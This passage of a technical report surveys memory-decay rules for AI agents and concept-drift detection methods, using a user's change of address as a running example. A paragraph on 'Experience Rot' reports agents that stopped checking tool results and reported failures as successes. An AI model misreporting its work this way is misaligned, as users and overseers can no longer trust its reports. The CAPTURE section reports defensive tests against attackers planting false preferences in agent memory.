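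They give no unit for *t*. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a system that measures it in days and deletes any memory whose retention falls below a threshold. If the assistant never recalls a memory, its retention drops to 37% after one day, 5% after three and 0.1% after a week. If a user mentioned her penicillin allergy once and it never came up again, the assistant would probably delete that memory within days.

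Neither paper's tests give much evidence on whether this kind of forgetting helps. Zhong and colleagues used 194 questions about ten days of simulated conversation, and the edge-device tests did not simulate the passage of time. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) keeps the same curve but makes a memory's strength grow with the logarithm of the number of times it is used, so the fifth use adds only about a quarter as much as the first. Strength also depends on the memory's importance, its emotional content and how often it has been confirmed.

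### Leeds and Bristol under each rule

The table gives the two records' scores on the day the user asks for a dentist. It leaves out relevance and importance to show how each rule scores the records' age and use alone. The rows use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Leeds | Bristol | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative Agents* recency, from last use | 0.30 | 0.79 | Bristol |
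| The same decay, from when the assistant stored the record | 0.0007 | 0.79 | Bristol |
| MemoryBank, in days | 0.19 | 0.14 | Leeds |
| ACT-R activation, with *d* = 0.5 | 0.14 | −0.35 | Leeds |

In MemoryBank, the Leeds memory has a strength of 6 after five recalls, so it decays less in ten idle days than the Bristol memory does in two. If the deletion threshold were 0.15, the assistant would delete the new information about Bristol and keep the old Leeds address.

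In ACT-R, if storing a record counts as its first use, Leeds has six traces with a sum of 1.15, and Bristol has one with a value of 0.71. Bristol had the higher activation at first but faded faster, like the newer name in the nurse example, and lost the lead after about 17 hours, when both sums were about 1.19. It can lead again only if the assistant uses it, which is less likely while it ranks below Leeds.

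The Bristol record also had the higher score under MemoryBank for about the first 38 hours. Under the recency rule in *Generative Agents*, it keeps the higher score as long as neither record is used, because both scores shrink by the same proportion each hour.

But that lead depends on when the assistant last needed the address. If it had looked up the Leeds address yesterday to track a parcel, that record's recency would be 0.89, and it would score higher under all three rules that account for use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends a weighted average of similarity and recency since last access. It claims that when old and new information conflict, recency "naturally prefers current truth". This is true only if the agent hasn't used the old information recently. Even with the original dates, the Leeds record scores higher under the textbook's formula if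 similarity has more than about 71% of the weight.

### Varying the speed of forgetting

Several designs from 2026 let some memories fade faster than others. *FadeMem* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps memories in a long-term and a short-term layer. It scores each memory's importance by adding its relevance to the recent conversation, its frequency of use and its recency. A memory enters the long-term layer when its score reaches 0.7 and drops to the short-term layer when the score falls below 0.3. The gap between the thresholds stops memories from switching back and forth.

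The memory's strength then follows this curve:

*v* = *v*₀ e^(−*λa*^*β*)

Here *v*₀ is the initial strength and *a* is the number of days since the agent stored the memory. The decay rate *λ* falls as importance rises, and *β* is 0.8 in the long-term layer and 1.2 in the short-term layer. A memory of zero importance would lose half its strength in about 11 days in the long-term layer and 5 days in the short-term layer. Each use restores some of the lost strength. The system removes memories that become too weak or go unused for too long.

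Age is measured from when the agent stored the memory, so the curve leaves Bristol much stronger than Leeds. If importance and the five recalls are ignored, Leeds would keep 7% of its strength in the long-term layer, while Bristol would keep 80% even in the short-term layer.

Wei and colleagues tested FadeMem on facts that changed. They simulated 30 days of conversation and inserted 4,075 conflicts between memories. FadeMem chose the right way to handle 66% of the contradictions and 87% of the updates, compared with 62% and 85% for Mem0, an existing memory system. A language model made these choices, rather than decay. It compares each new memory with similar older ones, and if it finds a contradiction, the system weakens the older memory. The result therefore supports checking for conflicts more than forgetting with age.

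In the same simulation, FadeMem retained 82.1% of critical facts using 55% of the storage, while Mem0 retained 78.4% using 100%. FadeMem also scored 29.4 to Mem0's 28.4 on questions that require combining several facts from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long synthetic conversations. FadeMem's score fell to 19.5 without the two layers, 22.9 without the conflict check and 13.6 without a step that merges related memories. None of these tests removed only decay, so its contribution is unclear.

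### Letting whole topics fade

*Oblivion* (Rana, Hung and colleagues, 2026) applies decay to clusters of memories on the same topic. A short summary of each cluster always stays loaded. When a question arrives, the system checks whether the memories already loaded are enough to answer it, and searches the full store only if they are not. After the system answers, a language model identifies which memories contributed, and the system strengthens only those.

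Each cluster has a retention score:

*R* = e^(−*n*/*S*), with *S* = (*U* + *F* + *ε*)*T*

Here *n* is the number of turns since the agent last used the cluster. *U* measures how useful the cluster has been, and *F* measures how often the agent has used it. Both are between 0 and 1. *T* sets the overall speed of forgetting, and *ε* is a small number that keeps *S* above zero. If *U* is 0.5, *F* is 0.3 and *T* is 10, retention falls to about 37% after 8 turns and 8% after 20. When the space for loaded memories runs out, memories with low retention are more likely to be removed from that space, but they remain in the store.

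The Leeds and Bristol records would probably belong to the same cluster, about the user's home. Using either record would refresh the cluster, so the cluster's retention score could not distinguish between them. Oblivion relies on the dates of individual facts to do that.

Rana and colleagues tested Oblivion on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. One of its categories covers facts that the user later changed. The baseline in the table uses no decay. It searches the history once and answers directly.

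| Model | Questions | Oblivion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All | 81.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Changed facts | 74.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | All | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Changed facts | 93.6% | 93.6% |

Oblivion did better overall but not on changed facts. With GPT-4o-mini, it got four fewer of the 78 questions right, which is weak evidence of harm. When the researchers supplied only the relevant conversations, the two systems tied on changed facts with GPT-4o-mini, and Oblivion scored 96.2% to the other system's 92.3% with GPT-4.1-mini.

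The gains were larger in GoodAI-LTM, a test in which several tasks overlap in one long conversation. With GPT-4.1-mini and the shortest memory span among the overlapping tests, Oblivion solved an average of 8.4 of 10 scenarios, compared with 6.3 when the model read as much of the conversation as would fit. The researchers varied *T* from 1 to 50 to test its effect on retention. They did not measure accuracy without decay, so Oblivion's advantage may come from its clusters or selective searching instead.

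### Learning how fast to forget

In *CAMeR*, Lai (2026) tried to learn a separate decay rate for each memory. In the basic version, every memory has a weight between 0 and 1. In each round of conversation, the system multiplies the weight by 0.99 and adds 0.2 if the memory matches the current question. A memory matches if 0.6 times its cosine similarity plus 0.4 times its keyword overlap exceeds 0.25. To choose memories for the reader, the system multiplies each memory's weight by its cosine similarity.

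Time here is measured in rounds of conversation, so the result for the dentist question depends on how much the user talks about other things. Suppose both records start with a weight of 1 and only the five recalls match the Leeds record. With one round a day, Leeds ranks higher, by 0.72 to 0.59. If the dates and facts stay the same but there are ten rounds a day, the Leeds record's weight decays much further between recalls, and Bristol ranks higher, by 0.49 to 0.09.

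Lai also trained a small neural network to predict a decay rate from each memory's weight, frequency and recency. The learned rates did worse than the fixed rate of 0.99. Memory weights fell to an average of 0.23, compared with 0.94 under the fixed rate, and barely distinguished useful memories from useless ones. Lai blames the shortage of training data, about 280 examples from 14 memories over 20 rounds. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how learned decay would perform with more data.

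The main test used 76 invented memories on eight topics, with between 0 and 37 questions about each topic over 100 rounds. None of the facts changed during the test. At the end, the average weight of memories that had matched at least one question was only 0.039 higher than that of memories that had matched none. Ranking by weight and similarity together improved precision, the share of retrieved memories that were relevant, by just 0.008 over ranking by similarity alone.

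In one example, Lai lists a memory about a pet python as correctly rejected for a question about the Python programming language, even though its score of 0.31 is above the threshold of 0.25. The same study includes a baseline called Oblivion, but this is a simple decay rule, not the system of the same name by Rana and colleagues, so its poor result does not count against their system.

### How much decay improves ranking

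Edogun and colleagues directly measured how decay affects ranking. Their system gives each fact a weight that falls with every turn and returns to 1 when the system retrieves the fact. Facts about the user's identity never decay. An ordinary fact drops out of the working store after 46 turns if the system never retrieves it, but lasts 206 turns if the system has retrieved it ten times.

In one memory system, adding a decay weight that favours recent memories to the ranking score lowered the share of questions whose answers the system could reach by 5.3 percentage points. The system now uses decay only to move facts from the working store to an archive, and it searches both for every question. The test used LoCoMo, which the system's developers warn may lack the corrections found in real conversations. It could therefore reveal the harm of favouring recent memories more easily than the benefit.

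*Caching for the Future* (2026) includes facts that expire, which makes it a fairer test. Its system gives different types of memory different decay rates. Removing decay changed the system's accuracy by no more than 1.3 points, both in answering questions and in judging whether facts were out of date. However, it lowered the study's measure of generalisation from +10.8 to +1.9.

*Route to Remember* (2026) found that the correlation between accuracy and the age of the retrieved fact was never stronger than 0.10, after controlling for the type and age of the question. A gradual decay curve would make most sense if memories became gradually less reliable with age, which the paper did not find. These results give little reason to expect much from adding a recency score to a search that already works well.

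### Adding or multiplying the signals

A system that uses several signals can add or multiply their scores. Adding lets a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another, while multiplying means that a score near zero on any signal rules the record out. Suppose the user asks which antibiotics she can take. The relevance figures below are invented, and recency follows the rule in *Generative Agents*.

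| Record | Relevance | Recency | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy, last used 400 days ago | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Visit to a pharmacy, a week ago | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Remark about a film, an hour ago | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Averaging ranks the film first, while multiplying ranks the pharmacy first, which is better, but both rank the allergy last. Reducing recency to a fifth of the weight fixes the average: the allergy rises to 0.72 and the pharmacy to 0.57, while the film falls to 0.28. The product is harder to fix because the allergy's recency is almost zero.

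One solution is to let different kinds of fact decay at different speeds. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) multiplies similarity by freshness, e^(−(age/*τ*)^*κ*), where *τ* is the shelf life of that kind of fact and *κ* controls the shape of the curve. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's current status, and the patient's present and former treatments both have a similarity of 0.8 to the question. The present treatment is 10 days old and has a shelf life of 98 days, so its freshness is 0.90 and its final score is 0.72. An allergy could have a shelf life so long that its freshness hardly falls.

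The rational analysis favours multiplication, which ACT-R carries out by adding logarithms. Problems arise when a system adds a logarithm to an ordinary similarity score, as Danig (2026), in *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems*, proposes. The part of Danig's score that depends on past use is:

*B* = ln(*n* + 1) − *d* ln(*t* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of successful uses, *t* is the time since the last one and *d* is the decay rate. If *d* is 0.5, *t* is in days and all five recalls count as successful, Leeds gets 0.59 and Bristol gets −0.55. The difference of 1.14 is larger than the full range of a similarity score from 0 to 1, so past use can outweigh similarity unless similarity has a larger weight. Danig's full score subtracts a penalty for outdated records, but something else has to detect which ones are outdated. Danig also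 warns that repetition can preserve an obsolete decision, and reports no measurements of how well the design works.

Edogun and colleagues combine ranks to avoid mixing scales. Each search method produces a ranked list, and a record in position *r* receives 1/(60 + *r*) points from that list. The system adds up each record's points. Neighbouring positions differ by only about 0.0003 points, so even a small bonus for recency can move a record past many others.

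### Age since storage or since last use

Time since last use is better suited to estimating whether the agent will need a record again, but it is a poor guide to whether the record is still true, because using an address does not confirm it. If the assistant retrieves both the Leeds and Bristol records to find the dentist, the time since last use resets for both, and they will look equally recent tomorrow.

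Measuring a record's age from when the agent stored it keeps that difference, but it also penalises facts that stay true, such as the user's date of birth. An agent could store both dates and a third for when the user last confirmed the fact. FadeMem comes close to this by measuring age from storage and letting each use restore some strength. Neither Wei and colleagues, Rana and colleagues, nor Lai compared the two ways of measuring age on the same data.

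### Fixed or learned weights

*Generative Agents* uses equal weights chosen by hand. In *Learning What to Remember*, Chen and Cheng (2026) tested whether a program could find better weights. They kept the top 30% of turns from each of 479 LongMemEval histories, which averaged about 500 turns, and measured how much of the evidence needed for a later question remained. In one version, the system chose which turns to keep before it knew the question, as an agent must when deciding what to delete. In the other, it already had the question, as it does during retrieval.

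| Ranking rule | Evidence kept, question unknown | Evidence kept, question known |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 77.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal weights | 65.7% | 93.9% |
| Similarity alone | 28.6% | 97.9% |
| Recency alone | 36.8% | |
| Random choice | 30.0% | |

The system measured each turn's similarity to the question when the question was known, and to the topic of the conversation otherwise. Recency alone did only slightly better than chance. The program found the best weights by making small random changes and keeping those that helped. When the question was unknown, it gave the most weight to reliability, followed by emotional intensity and relevance to the user, and no weight to similarity to the topic. Reliability was higher for the user's own statements than for the model's. A neural network using the same signals scored 77.3%, no better than the weighted sum.

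This is good evidence that learned weights can beat equal ones, but the weighted sums did not include recency or frequency, so it doesn't show how much weight those two should have. Chen and Cheng also measured whether the evidence was kept, not whether a model gave the right answer, so a history with both the old address and the new one could score perfectly.

### Different questions need different weights

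When the question was known, similarity alone kept 97.9% of the evidence, while weighting the signals equally kept 93.9%. Adding signals can therefore make retrieval worse if the weights are wrong for the task. When the question was unknown, those same signals were much more useful than similarity. An agent may need different weights for deciding what to keep and what to retrieve.

The right weights also vary between questions. To find a dentist near the user's home, the assistant needs her latest address, so recency should count for a lot. If she asks for the name of the dentist she saw in the spring, a strong preference for recent records would make the name harder to retrieve. For the question about antibiotics, recency hardly matters.

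Some systems adjust the weights during use. *EvolveMem* (2026) uses a language model to tune retrieval separately for each type of question. It can change how quickly records decay, switch decay off, or choose between adding scores and combining ranks. *Learn to Memorize* (2025) trains a small component that sets the weights for each situation and each memory.

Both approaches require the system to tell from a question what kind of memory is needed. Edogun and colleagues doubt that a system can do this reliably, so they decided against a setting that seemed to help with only some types of question. The dentist request shows why this is difficult, because it doesn't mention time and the assistant has to work out that "near my home" means her current home.

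## Concept drift: how learning systems discard outdated data

Programs that learn from a continuous stream of data, such as spam filters and price forecasters, had to deal with outdated information long before AI agents did. A pattern they learned last year may no longer hold. They usually compare many observations of the same thing and give less weight to those from before the pattern changed.

### What counts as drift

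Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data a system learns from. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define it as a difference between two joint distributions:

*p*₀(*X*, *y*) ≠ *p*₁(*X*, *y*)

Here *X* is the input, *y* is the outcome the system has to predict, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ give the probability of each combination of the two at an earlier and a later time. This joint probability is the product of *p*(*X*), how often an input occurs, and *p*(*y*|*X*), how likely an outcome is for that input, and either can change without the other.

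Gama and colleagues give the example of a program that selects property news for someone looking for a flat. If a new editor changes how the articles are written, the reader still wants the ones about flats. This is virtual drift, in which only the inputs change. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, articles about holiday homes become relevant and articles about flats stop being relevant. This is real drift, because the program should now classify the same article differently. The user's move to Bristol is also real drift, because it changes the correct answer to "Where does the user live?"

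Drift also varies in speed. It is sudden when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration, and incremental when a sensor slowly wears out. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) defines gradual drift as a period in which the data come from both the old and the new process. For example, the property reader might go back to looking at flats now and then before losing interest. Recurring drift brings back an earlier state, as with fashions and seasons. A single odd reading is not drift, and a system that adapts to it will get worse.

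### Windows and fading factors

Passive methods discount old data on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed. A sliding window keeps the last *n* observations and drops the rest. A fading factor *α*, between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of every earlier observation each time a new one arrives, so an observation from *j* steps ago has a weight of *α*^*j*.

After a sudden change, a window of 27 observations contains some outdated data for 27 steps and then none. With a fading factor of 0.95, the influence of the outdated data halves about every 14 steps but never reaches zero. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) derives both results and shows that, under steady drift, an estimate with a fading factor trails the true value by a constant amount.

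Some decay rules in agent memory have the same form. The factor of 0.99 per round in *CAMeR*, for example, gives a half-life of 69 rounds. But in a data stream, old observations lose weight so that newer ones of the same quantity can outweigh them. In an agent's memory, decay lowers the score of a single record, and there may be no newer record of the same fact to take its place.

### How long a window should be

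A short window leaves the estimate at the mercy of noise, and a long one includes too much outdated data. Suppose that a system estimates a quantity by averaging the last *n* observations. The observations vary randomly around the true value with variance *s*², and the true value rises by *d* at each step. Averaging reduces the variance to *s*²/*n*. The average observation in the window is about *n*/2 steps old, so the estimate lags behind the truth by about *dn*/2. The expected squared error is therefore about

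*s*²/*n* + (*dn*/2)²

For *s* = 1 and *d* = 0.01, it works out as follows:

| Window *n* | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |

Setting the derivative with respect to *n* to zero gives −*s*²/*n*² + *d*²*n*/2 = 0, so the best window satisfies *n*³ = 2*s*²/*d*². Here *n*³ is 20,000, so the best window is about 27 observations. A commute that varies by about 10 minutes from day to day and lengthens by 0.1 minutes a day has the same ratio of noise to drift, so an assistant should estimate it from the last 27 journeys. Because of the cube root, making the drift eight times as fast shortens the best window by only a factor of four.

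The calculation assumes that the drift never stops. *PEARL* (2026), a study of changing user preferences, calls this unrealistic because people's preferences tend to change quickly for a time and then settle. No fixed window suits both phases, since one short enough for the period of change discards useful data once preferences are stable.

Gama and colleagues add that recent data may not be the most relevant if the data are noisy or old patterns return. There are also changes that no method can follow. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) gives the example of a rule that flips at random after every observation.

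### Detecting a change from errors

Active methods keep old data until there is evidence of a change. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, look for this evidence in the model's own mistakes. Their Drift Detection Method, or DDM, relies on the expectation that a model's error rate will fall as it learns from a stable process. After *i* predictions with an error rate of *p*, the standard deviation of that rate is

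*σ* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*)

The system stores *p*ₘᵢₙ and *σ*ₘᵢₙ, the values of *p* and *σ* when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when *p* + *σ* reaches *p*ₘᵢₙ + 2*σ*ₘᵢₙ and declares drift at *p*ₘᵢₙ + 3*σ*ₘᵢₙ. It then trains a new model using only the examples received since the warning. If the error rate falls again after a warning, the system keeps the old model. The statistics behind these limits require more than 30 examples.

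Suppose that a model has made 10 mistakes in 100 predictions, its best record so far. Then *p*ₘᵢₙ is 0.10 and *σ*ₘᵢₙ is 0.03, so the warning level is 0.16 and the drift level is 0.19. The process then changes, and every other prediction is wrong, starting with the next one. The method gives a warning at the seventh prediction after the change and declares drift at the fifteenth, so the new model is trained on the nine examples from the seventh to the fifteenth.

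Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market. The task was to predict how the price would move relative to its recent average. The table gives the error rates of a decision tree trained on different parts of the data. The last row is the best result from more than 130 training periods, and the researchers could identify it only by looking at the test answers.

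| Training data | Error on the last day | Error on the last week |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier records | 18.7% | 23.5% |
| The last year | 12.5% | 24.7% |
| Records chosen by DDM | 10.4% | 19.9% |
| Best period in hindsight | 10.4% | 19.0% |

A fixed window of one year helped with one test and hurt slightly with the other, while DDM came close to the best possible choice in both. To predict the last day, DDM used only the latest 3,836 records, about 80 days. It also raised no alarms on census data from a single point in time, where there should have been no drift. On artificial data with known changes, DDM greatly reduced the errors of neural networks in most cases but did little for a perceptron, a much simpler model.

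The Page-Hinkley test can monitor any numerical signal, such as the size of a forecast's error. For each new value *x*, the system adds *x* − *x̄* − *k* to a running total, where *x̄* is the average so far and *k* is a tolerance for small changes. While the process is stable, the total tends to fall. The test signals a change when the total has risen more than a threshold *λ* above its lowest point.

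If *k* is 1 and *λ* is 20, and a courier's arrival times were off by 5 minutes on each of 200 deliveries but are now off by 9, each new delivery adds about 9 − 5 − 1 = 3 to the total, and the alarm comes at the seventh. *NOMAD* (2025), which uses the test to decide when to adapt its forecasting models, notes that a smaller *λ* lets the test detect changes sooner but may cause more false alarms.

### ADWIN

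Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed a method that sets the window's length from the data. ADWIN lets its window grow while the data look stable. It considers splits of the window into an older part with *n*₀ values and a newer part with *n*₁, and drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

*ε* = √(ln(4*n*/*δ*)/(2*m*)), where *m* = 1/(1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁)

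The values must lie between 0 and 1, *n* is the length of the whole window, and *δ* is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average. If the true average is constant throughout the window, the chance of a cut at any given step is at most *δ*. If the true averages of the two parts differ by more than 2*ε*, ADWIN shortens the window with probability at least 1 − *δ*. In Gama and colleagues' survey, *m* is printed as twice the value given here, which lowers the threshold by about 30%, so the inequality no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate.

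Suppose a model made 10 mistakes in its older 100 predictions and 45 in its newer 100, and that *δ* is 0.05. Then *m* is 50, and *ε* is √(9.68/100), or 0.31. The error rates differ by 0.35, which is more than *ε*, so ADWIN drops the older 100 results. If the same rates came from ten older and ten newer predictions, *ε* would be 0.86 and ADWIN would keep all 20 results.

A guarantee against false alarms makes the method slow on small samples. If 100 values in a row are 0 and the next is 1, the averages before and after a split at that point differ by 1, but the threshold is above 1, so the method can't make a cut. It takes five 1s in a row to trigger one. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) found the same weakness when it compared drift detectors on forecasts of cloud server load, using short data streams, such as one of 300 samples. ADWIN and DDM raised no alarm for any of the four kinds of drift it tested,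 and Page-Hinkley raised one for each. Updating the model every eight steps, with or without evidence of drift, worked better than all three.

### Old concepts that come back

A system that discards everything from before a change has to relearn the old state from scratch if it returns. Fading factors have the same problem. As *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* points out, they discount data by age and treat a returning concept like a new one. Widmer and Kubat kept old concepts in a separate store to avoid this.

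Their FLORA2 program learns rules from a window of recent examples. When its accuracy is below 70% and still falling, or its rules suddenly become complicated, it shortens the window by 20%. When the rules look stable, it keeps the window the same size, and otherwise it lets the window grow. FLORA3 adds the store, where it saves the current rules whenever they are stable. When it sees the same signs of drift that make FLORA2 shorten the window, it takes the saved set that best fits the examples in the window, refits it to those examples, and adopts the result if it is simpler than the current rules. Refitting matters because an old concept rarely returns in exactly the same form.

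Widmer and Kubat tested the two programs on blocks of different sizes, colours and shapes. The rule to be learned changed every 40 examples, from "small and red" to "green or circular" to "medium or large", and the cycle ran three times. Once the rules began to repeat, FLORA3 recovered faster than FLORA2 after almost every change. But it did worse when the third rule appeared for the first time, because it sometimes brought back an old rule by mistake. It also saved four to seven sets of rules in most runs, although there were only three rules to learn.

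Noise and very slow drift made FLORA3 unstable because a single contrary example was enough to disqualify a rule. FLORA4 therefore keeps a rule as long as its record of correct predictions is reliably better than chance.

An assistant might encounter recurring drift with a student who lives in Bristol during term and in Leeds over the summer. If the assistant erased the Leeds address in October, it would have to ask for it again in June. Keeping the address would avoid this, but the assistant could then use it by mistake during term.

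### What an agent's memory can supply

These methods need repeated observations of the same quantity. DDM also requires feedback on whether each prediction was right. Page-Hinkley and ADWIN can monitor raw data without this feedback, but real drift may not show in the inputs. Gama and colleagues say that methods for handling real drift typically rely on feedback about the system's predictions.

An agent does get repeated observations of some things it remembers. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 sustained interests in about a million records of what people engaged with online. Some interests grew, some faded, and some came in short bursts that could be passing curiosity or the start of a lasting interest. An assistant could estimate a user's taste in films from such data and use a window or a fading factor to keep the estimate current. An agent also gets repeated evidence about tools and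 websites, because it sees what happens each time it uses them.

An address is different because the user stated hers only once, and the assistant's five recalls added no evidence for it. Her remark about the lease is a single contrary observation, too little for DDM or ADWIN. But a person who heard "I've moved to Bristol" would not wait for four more statements before believing it. People rarely get their own address wrong, so *s* in the window formula is close to zero, and the best window contains only the latest observation. That is enough when the user states her address clearly, but her remark about the lease was not a clear statement. The difficult part is working out what it implies about where she lives, which drift detectors are not designed to do.

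Feedback is also scarce. Gama and colleagues point out that a personal assistant would not need to predict the true answers if they were easy to get. Once the user complains about a booking in Leeds, the assistant doesn't need a statistical test to detect that its information is outdated.

The store also holds many facts that can change independently, so a rising error rate across all tasks would show that something is out of date but not which record. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) calls this a "localization gap" and adds that feedback usually concerns a task's final result rather than the individual memories behind it. Monitoring each record separately would solve this but leave very few observations per record.

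### Drift detection for language-model agents

In early 2026, *SoK* (2026), a review of the reusable skills that agents store, found that existing systems still largely lacked proactive drift detection. Since then, several groups have adapted it to agent memory, mostly for memories that the agent can test.

Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, study agents that save the result of a long chain of reasoning to reuse it in one step. Many such systems decide whether to trust a memory by counting its successes and failures. Zhou and colleagues prove that such a counter, if it has an upper limit, is a form of CUSUM, the test on which Page-Hinkley is based. If successes and failures count equally, the counter is suited to detecting a drop in a memory's accuracy from 95% to 5%. But a change in the facts may only reduce accuracy to 75%. Successes then still outnumber failures,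 so the counter keeps recovering. To detect this smaller drop, one failure should count as much as about seven successes. With those weights, the system detects the change after 41 uses, 5.7 times as fast as with equal weights.

Counters without an upper limit are worse. If a memory has been right 100 times in a row and a change makes it wrong three times out of four, its score falls by an average of 0.5 per use, so it takes about 200 more uses to reach zero. If it is wrong only one time in four, its score tends to keep rising.

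Zhou and colleagues tested this with five language models on questions that required several steps of reasoning, and edited the underlying facts during the test. Counters modelled on two existing systems, ExpeL and ACE, led to 7.0 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers as the researchers' method. In one example, their method checked 33 answers from a memory before treating it as reliable. An edit then reduced the memory's accuracy from 100% to 37%, and the method raised an alarm at the fourth checked answer. The counters never retired that memory. It gave 2,427 outdated answers with the counters and 29 with the researchers' method.

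All of this requires a way to check the answers. The paper also proves a limit for any safe method that learns only from such checks. If a memory is rarely used, the facts may change again before the memory has passed enough checks. This applies to most personal facts.

Yin and Du's system, GLOVE, detects outdated records without being given the right answers. It compares the outcome of an action with the outcomes recorded when the agent took the same action in the same situation before. If several outcomes in a row are very unlikely given those records, GLOVE repeats the action to collect new outcomes and replaces the old records. If it can't repeat the action, it stops using the old records and waits until the situation comes up again.

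The number of repeats needed depends on how random the outcome is. Yin and Du's formula requires 220 trials to estimate the probabilities of two possible outcomes to within a total error of 0.2, with 95% confidence. One trial is enough for a website button that either always works or never does. GLOVE improved adaptation in tests that ranged from web navigation to a real robot. An assistant can't check a user's address by repeating an action, but it can ask her.

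*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a system with six possible responses to a statement that contradicts a stored preference. The system can ask the user, keep the old preference, add a new one, revise the old one, limit the old one to certain situations, or quarantine the new statement. A quarantined statement cannot affect answers, and the system drops it after about 14 days if nothing confirms it. *PreCoMem* (2026) likewise puts ambiguous signs of change in a "waiting room" before revising a belief. Both designs resemble the warning stage in DDM, when the system collects evidence before it abandons the old model.

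Hossain and colleagues trained a model to choose among these responses and tested it on simulated conversations. Some contained real changes of preference, some contained sarcasm, typing errors or weak evidence, and others contained false preferences planted by an attacker.

| Method | Real changes followed | Ambiguous remarks wrongly accepted | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval that favours recent records | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
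| Standard neural network with the same training labels | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

Favouring recent records worked best for following real changes but was worst at avoiding false ones. CAPTURE did no better than this rule on sudden changes. Its advantage came from recurring changes and preferences that apply only in some situations. Most of the improvement seems to come from training on labelled examples, since an ordinary network trained with the same labels performed almost as well. On a separate benchmark of changing preferences without attacks, favouring recent records scored 79% to CAPTURE's 78% at revising beliefs, but 58% to CAPTURE's 72% at resolving contradictions.

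An agent may not notice its own failures even when it could observe them. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tools whose behaviour changed without notice. After using a tool successfully, the agents stopped checking its results, and when the change caused failures, they reported them as successes. A detector that relied on those reports would have shown no rise in the error rate. Labelling the tool's version or pointing the agent to the documentation did not reliably help. Checking the stored result did, but it required extra calls to the model.

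*When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) uses the term "trigger blindness" for a related weakness in memory systems that update only when a new observation arrives. If the user had moved to Bristol without mentioning the lease, a drift detector would have had nothing to examine, and the assistant would have had to ask her whether she still lived in Leeds.

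## Whether a memory will be needed and whether it is still true

Cognitive models estimate how likely a memory is to be needed, while drift methods estimate whether old data still describe the world. Search engines face both problems because they work from stored copies of web pages, which go out of date when the pages change. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) describes the standard model, in which each page has one rate at which users request it and a separate, independent rate at which it changes. An article on the Battle of Hastings may get thousands of requests a day and hardly ever change, while a village cinema's listings may change daily and get few requests. Many designs for agent memory use a single number for both how likely a memory is to be needed and how likely it is to still be true.

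### The argument for decay by disuse

The case for treating decay as a remedy for outdated beliefs can be set out like this:

1. Decay lowers the scores of records that the agent rarely uses.
2. Records with low scores rarely reach the reader.
3. The records that the agent rarely uses are the ones that have changed.
4. Therefore, outdated records rarely reach the reader.

The first statement is true by design and the second is mostly true, but the argument fails at the third. Anderson and Schooler's data support the similar claim that unused items are less likely to be needed, but they did not measure whether those items were true.

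Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, explicitly treat disuse as a sign that a memory may no longer be true. They adopt a decay formula based on the time since a memory's last successful retrieval, and say it lets a system discard items "less likely to remain valid". Their framework also checks for contradictions, so it does not depend on decay alone. *NeuSymMS* (2026) describes a system that deactivates some kinds of fact after about 24 hours if the agent has rarely used them, but moves them to long-term memory after about three uses. If the system treats a flight time as one of these facts, a traveller who asks for it three times on the way to the airport will cause it to be stored long-term shortly before it becomes outdated.

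The same confusion appears in psychology. In *Adaptive forgetting speed in working memory*, De Jong, Wilhelm and Akyürek (2024) showed people a colour, then either asked them to reproduce it after one or three seconds or replaced it with a new colour. People's errors grew by 2.05 degrees on the colour wheel per second when the chance of being asked fell with time, and by 1.13 degrees per second when it rose. A second experiment, which compared a falling chance with a constant one, found no significant difference. The researchers describe the quickly forgotten colours as "outdated", but the right answer never changed, only the chance that a colour would be asked about.

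Disuse can sometimes be evidence that a fact has changed. A user who leaves her gym, for example, will stop asking about its classes. Use can also be evidence that a memory is still true if each use tests it, as when a door code opens the door. But many of an assistant's uses of personal facts, such as reading out an address, don't test them.

### A simple model of validity

A better estimate of validity starts from how fast facts of a given kind change. Suppose they change at a constant rate *r*, so that a fact that is still true has a probability *r* d*a* of changing in the next short interval d*a*. If *v*(*a*) is the probability that a fact of age *a* is still true, then

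*v*(*a* + d*a*) = *v*(*a*)(1 − *r* d*a*)

This gives d*v*/d*a* = −*rv*. If the fact was certainly true at age zero, the solution is

*v*(*a*) = e^(−*ra*)

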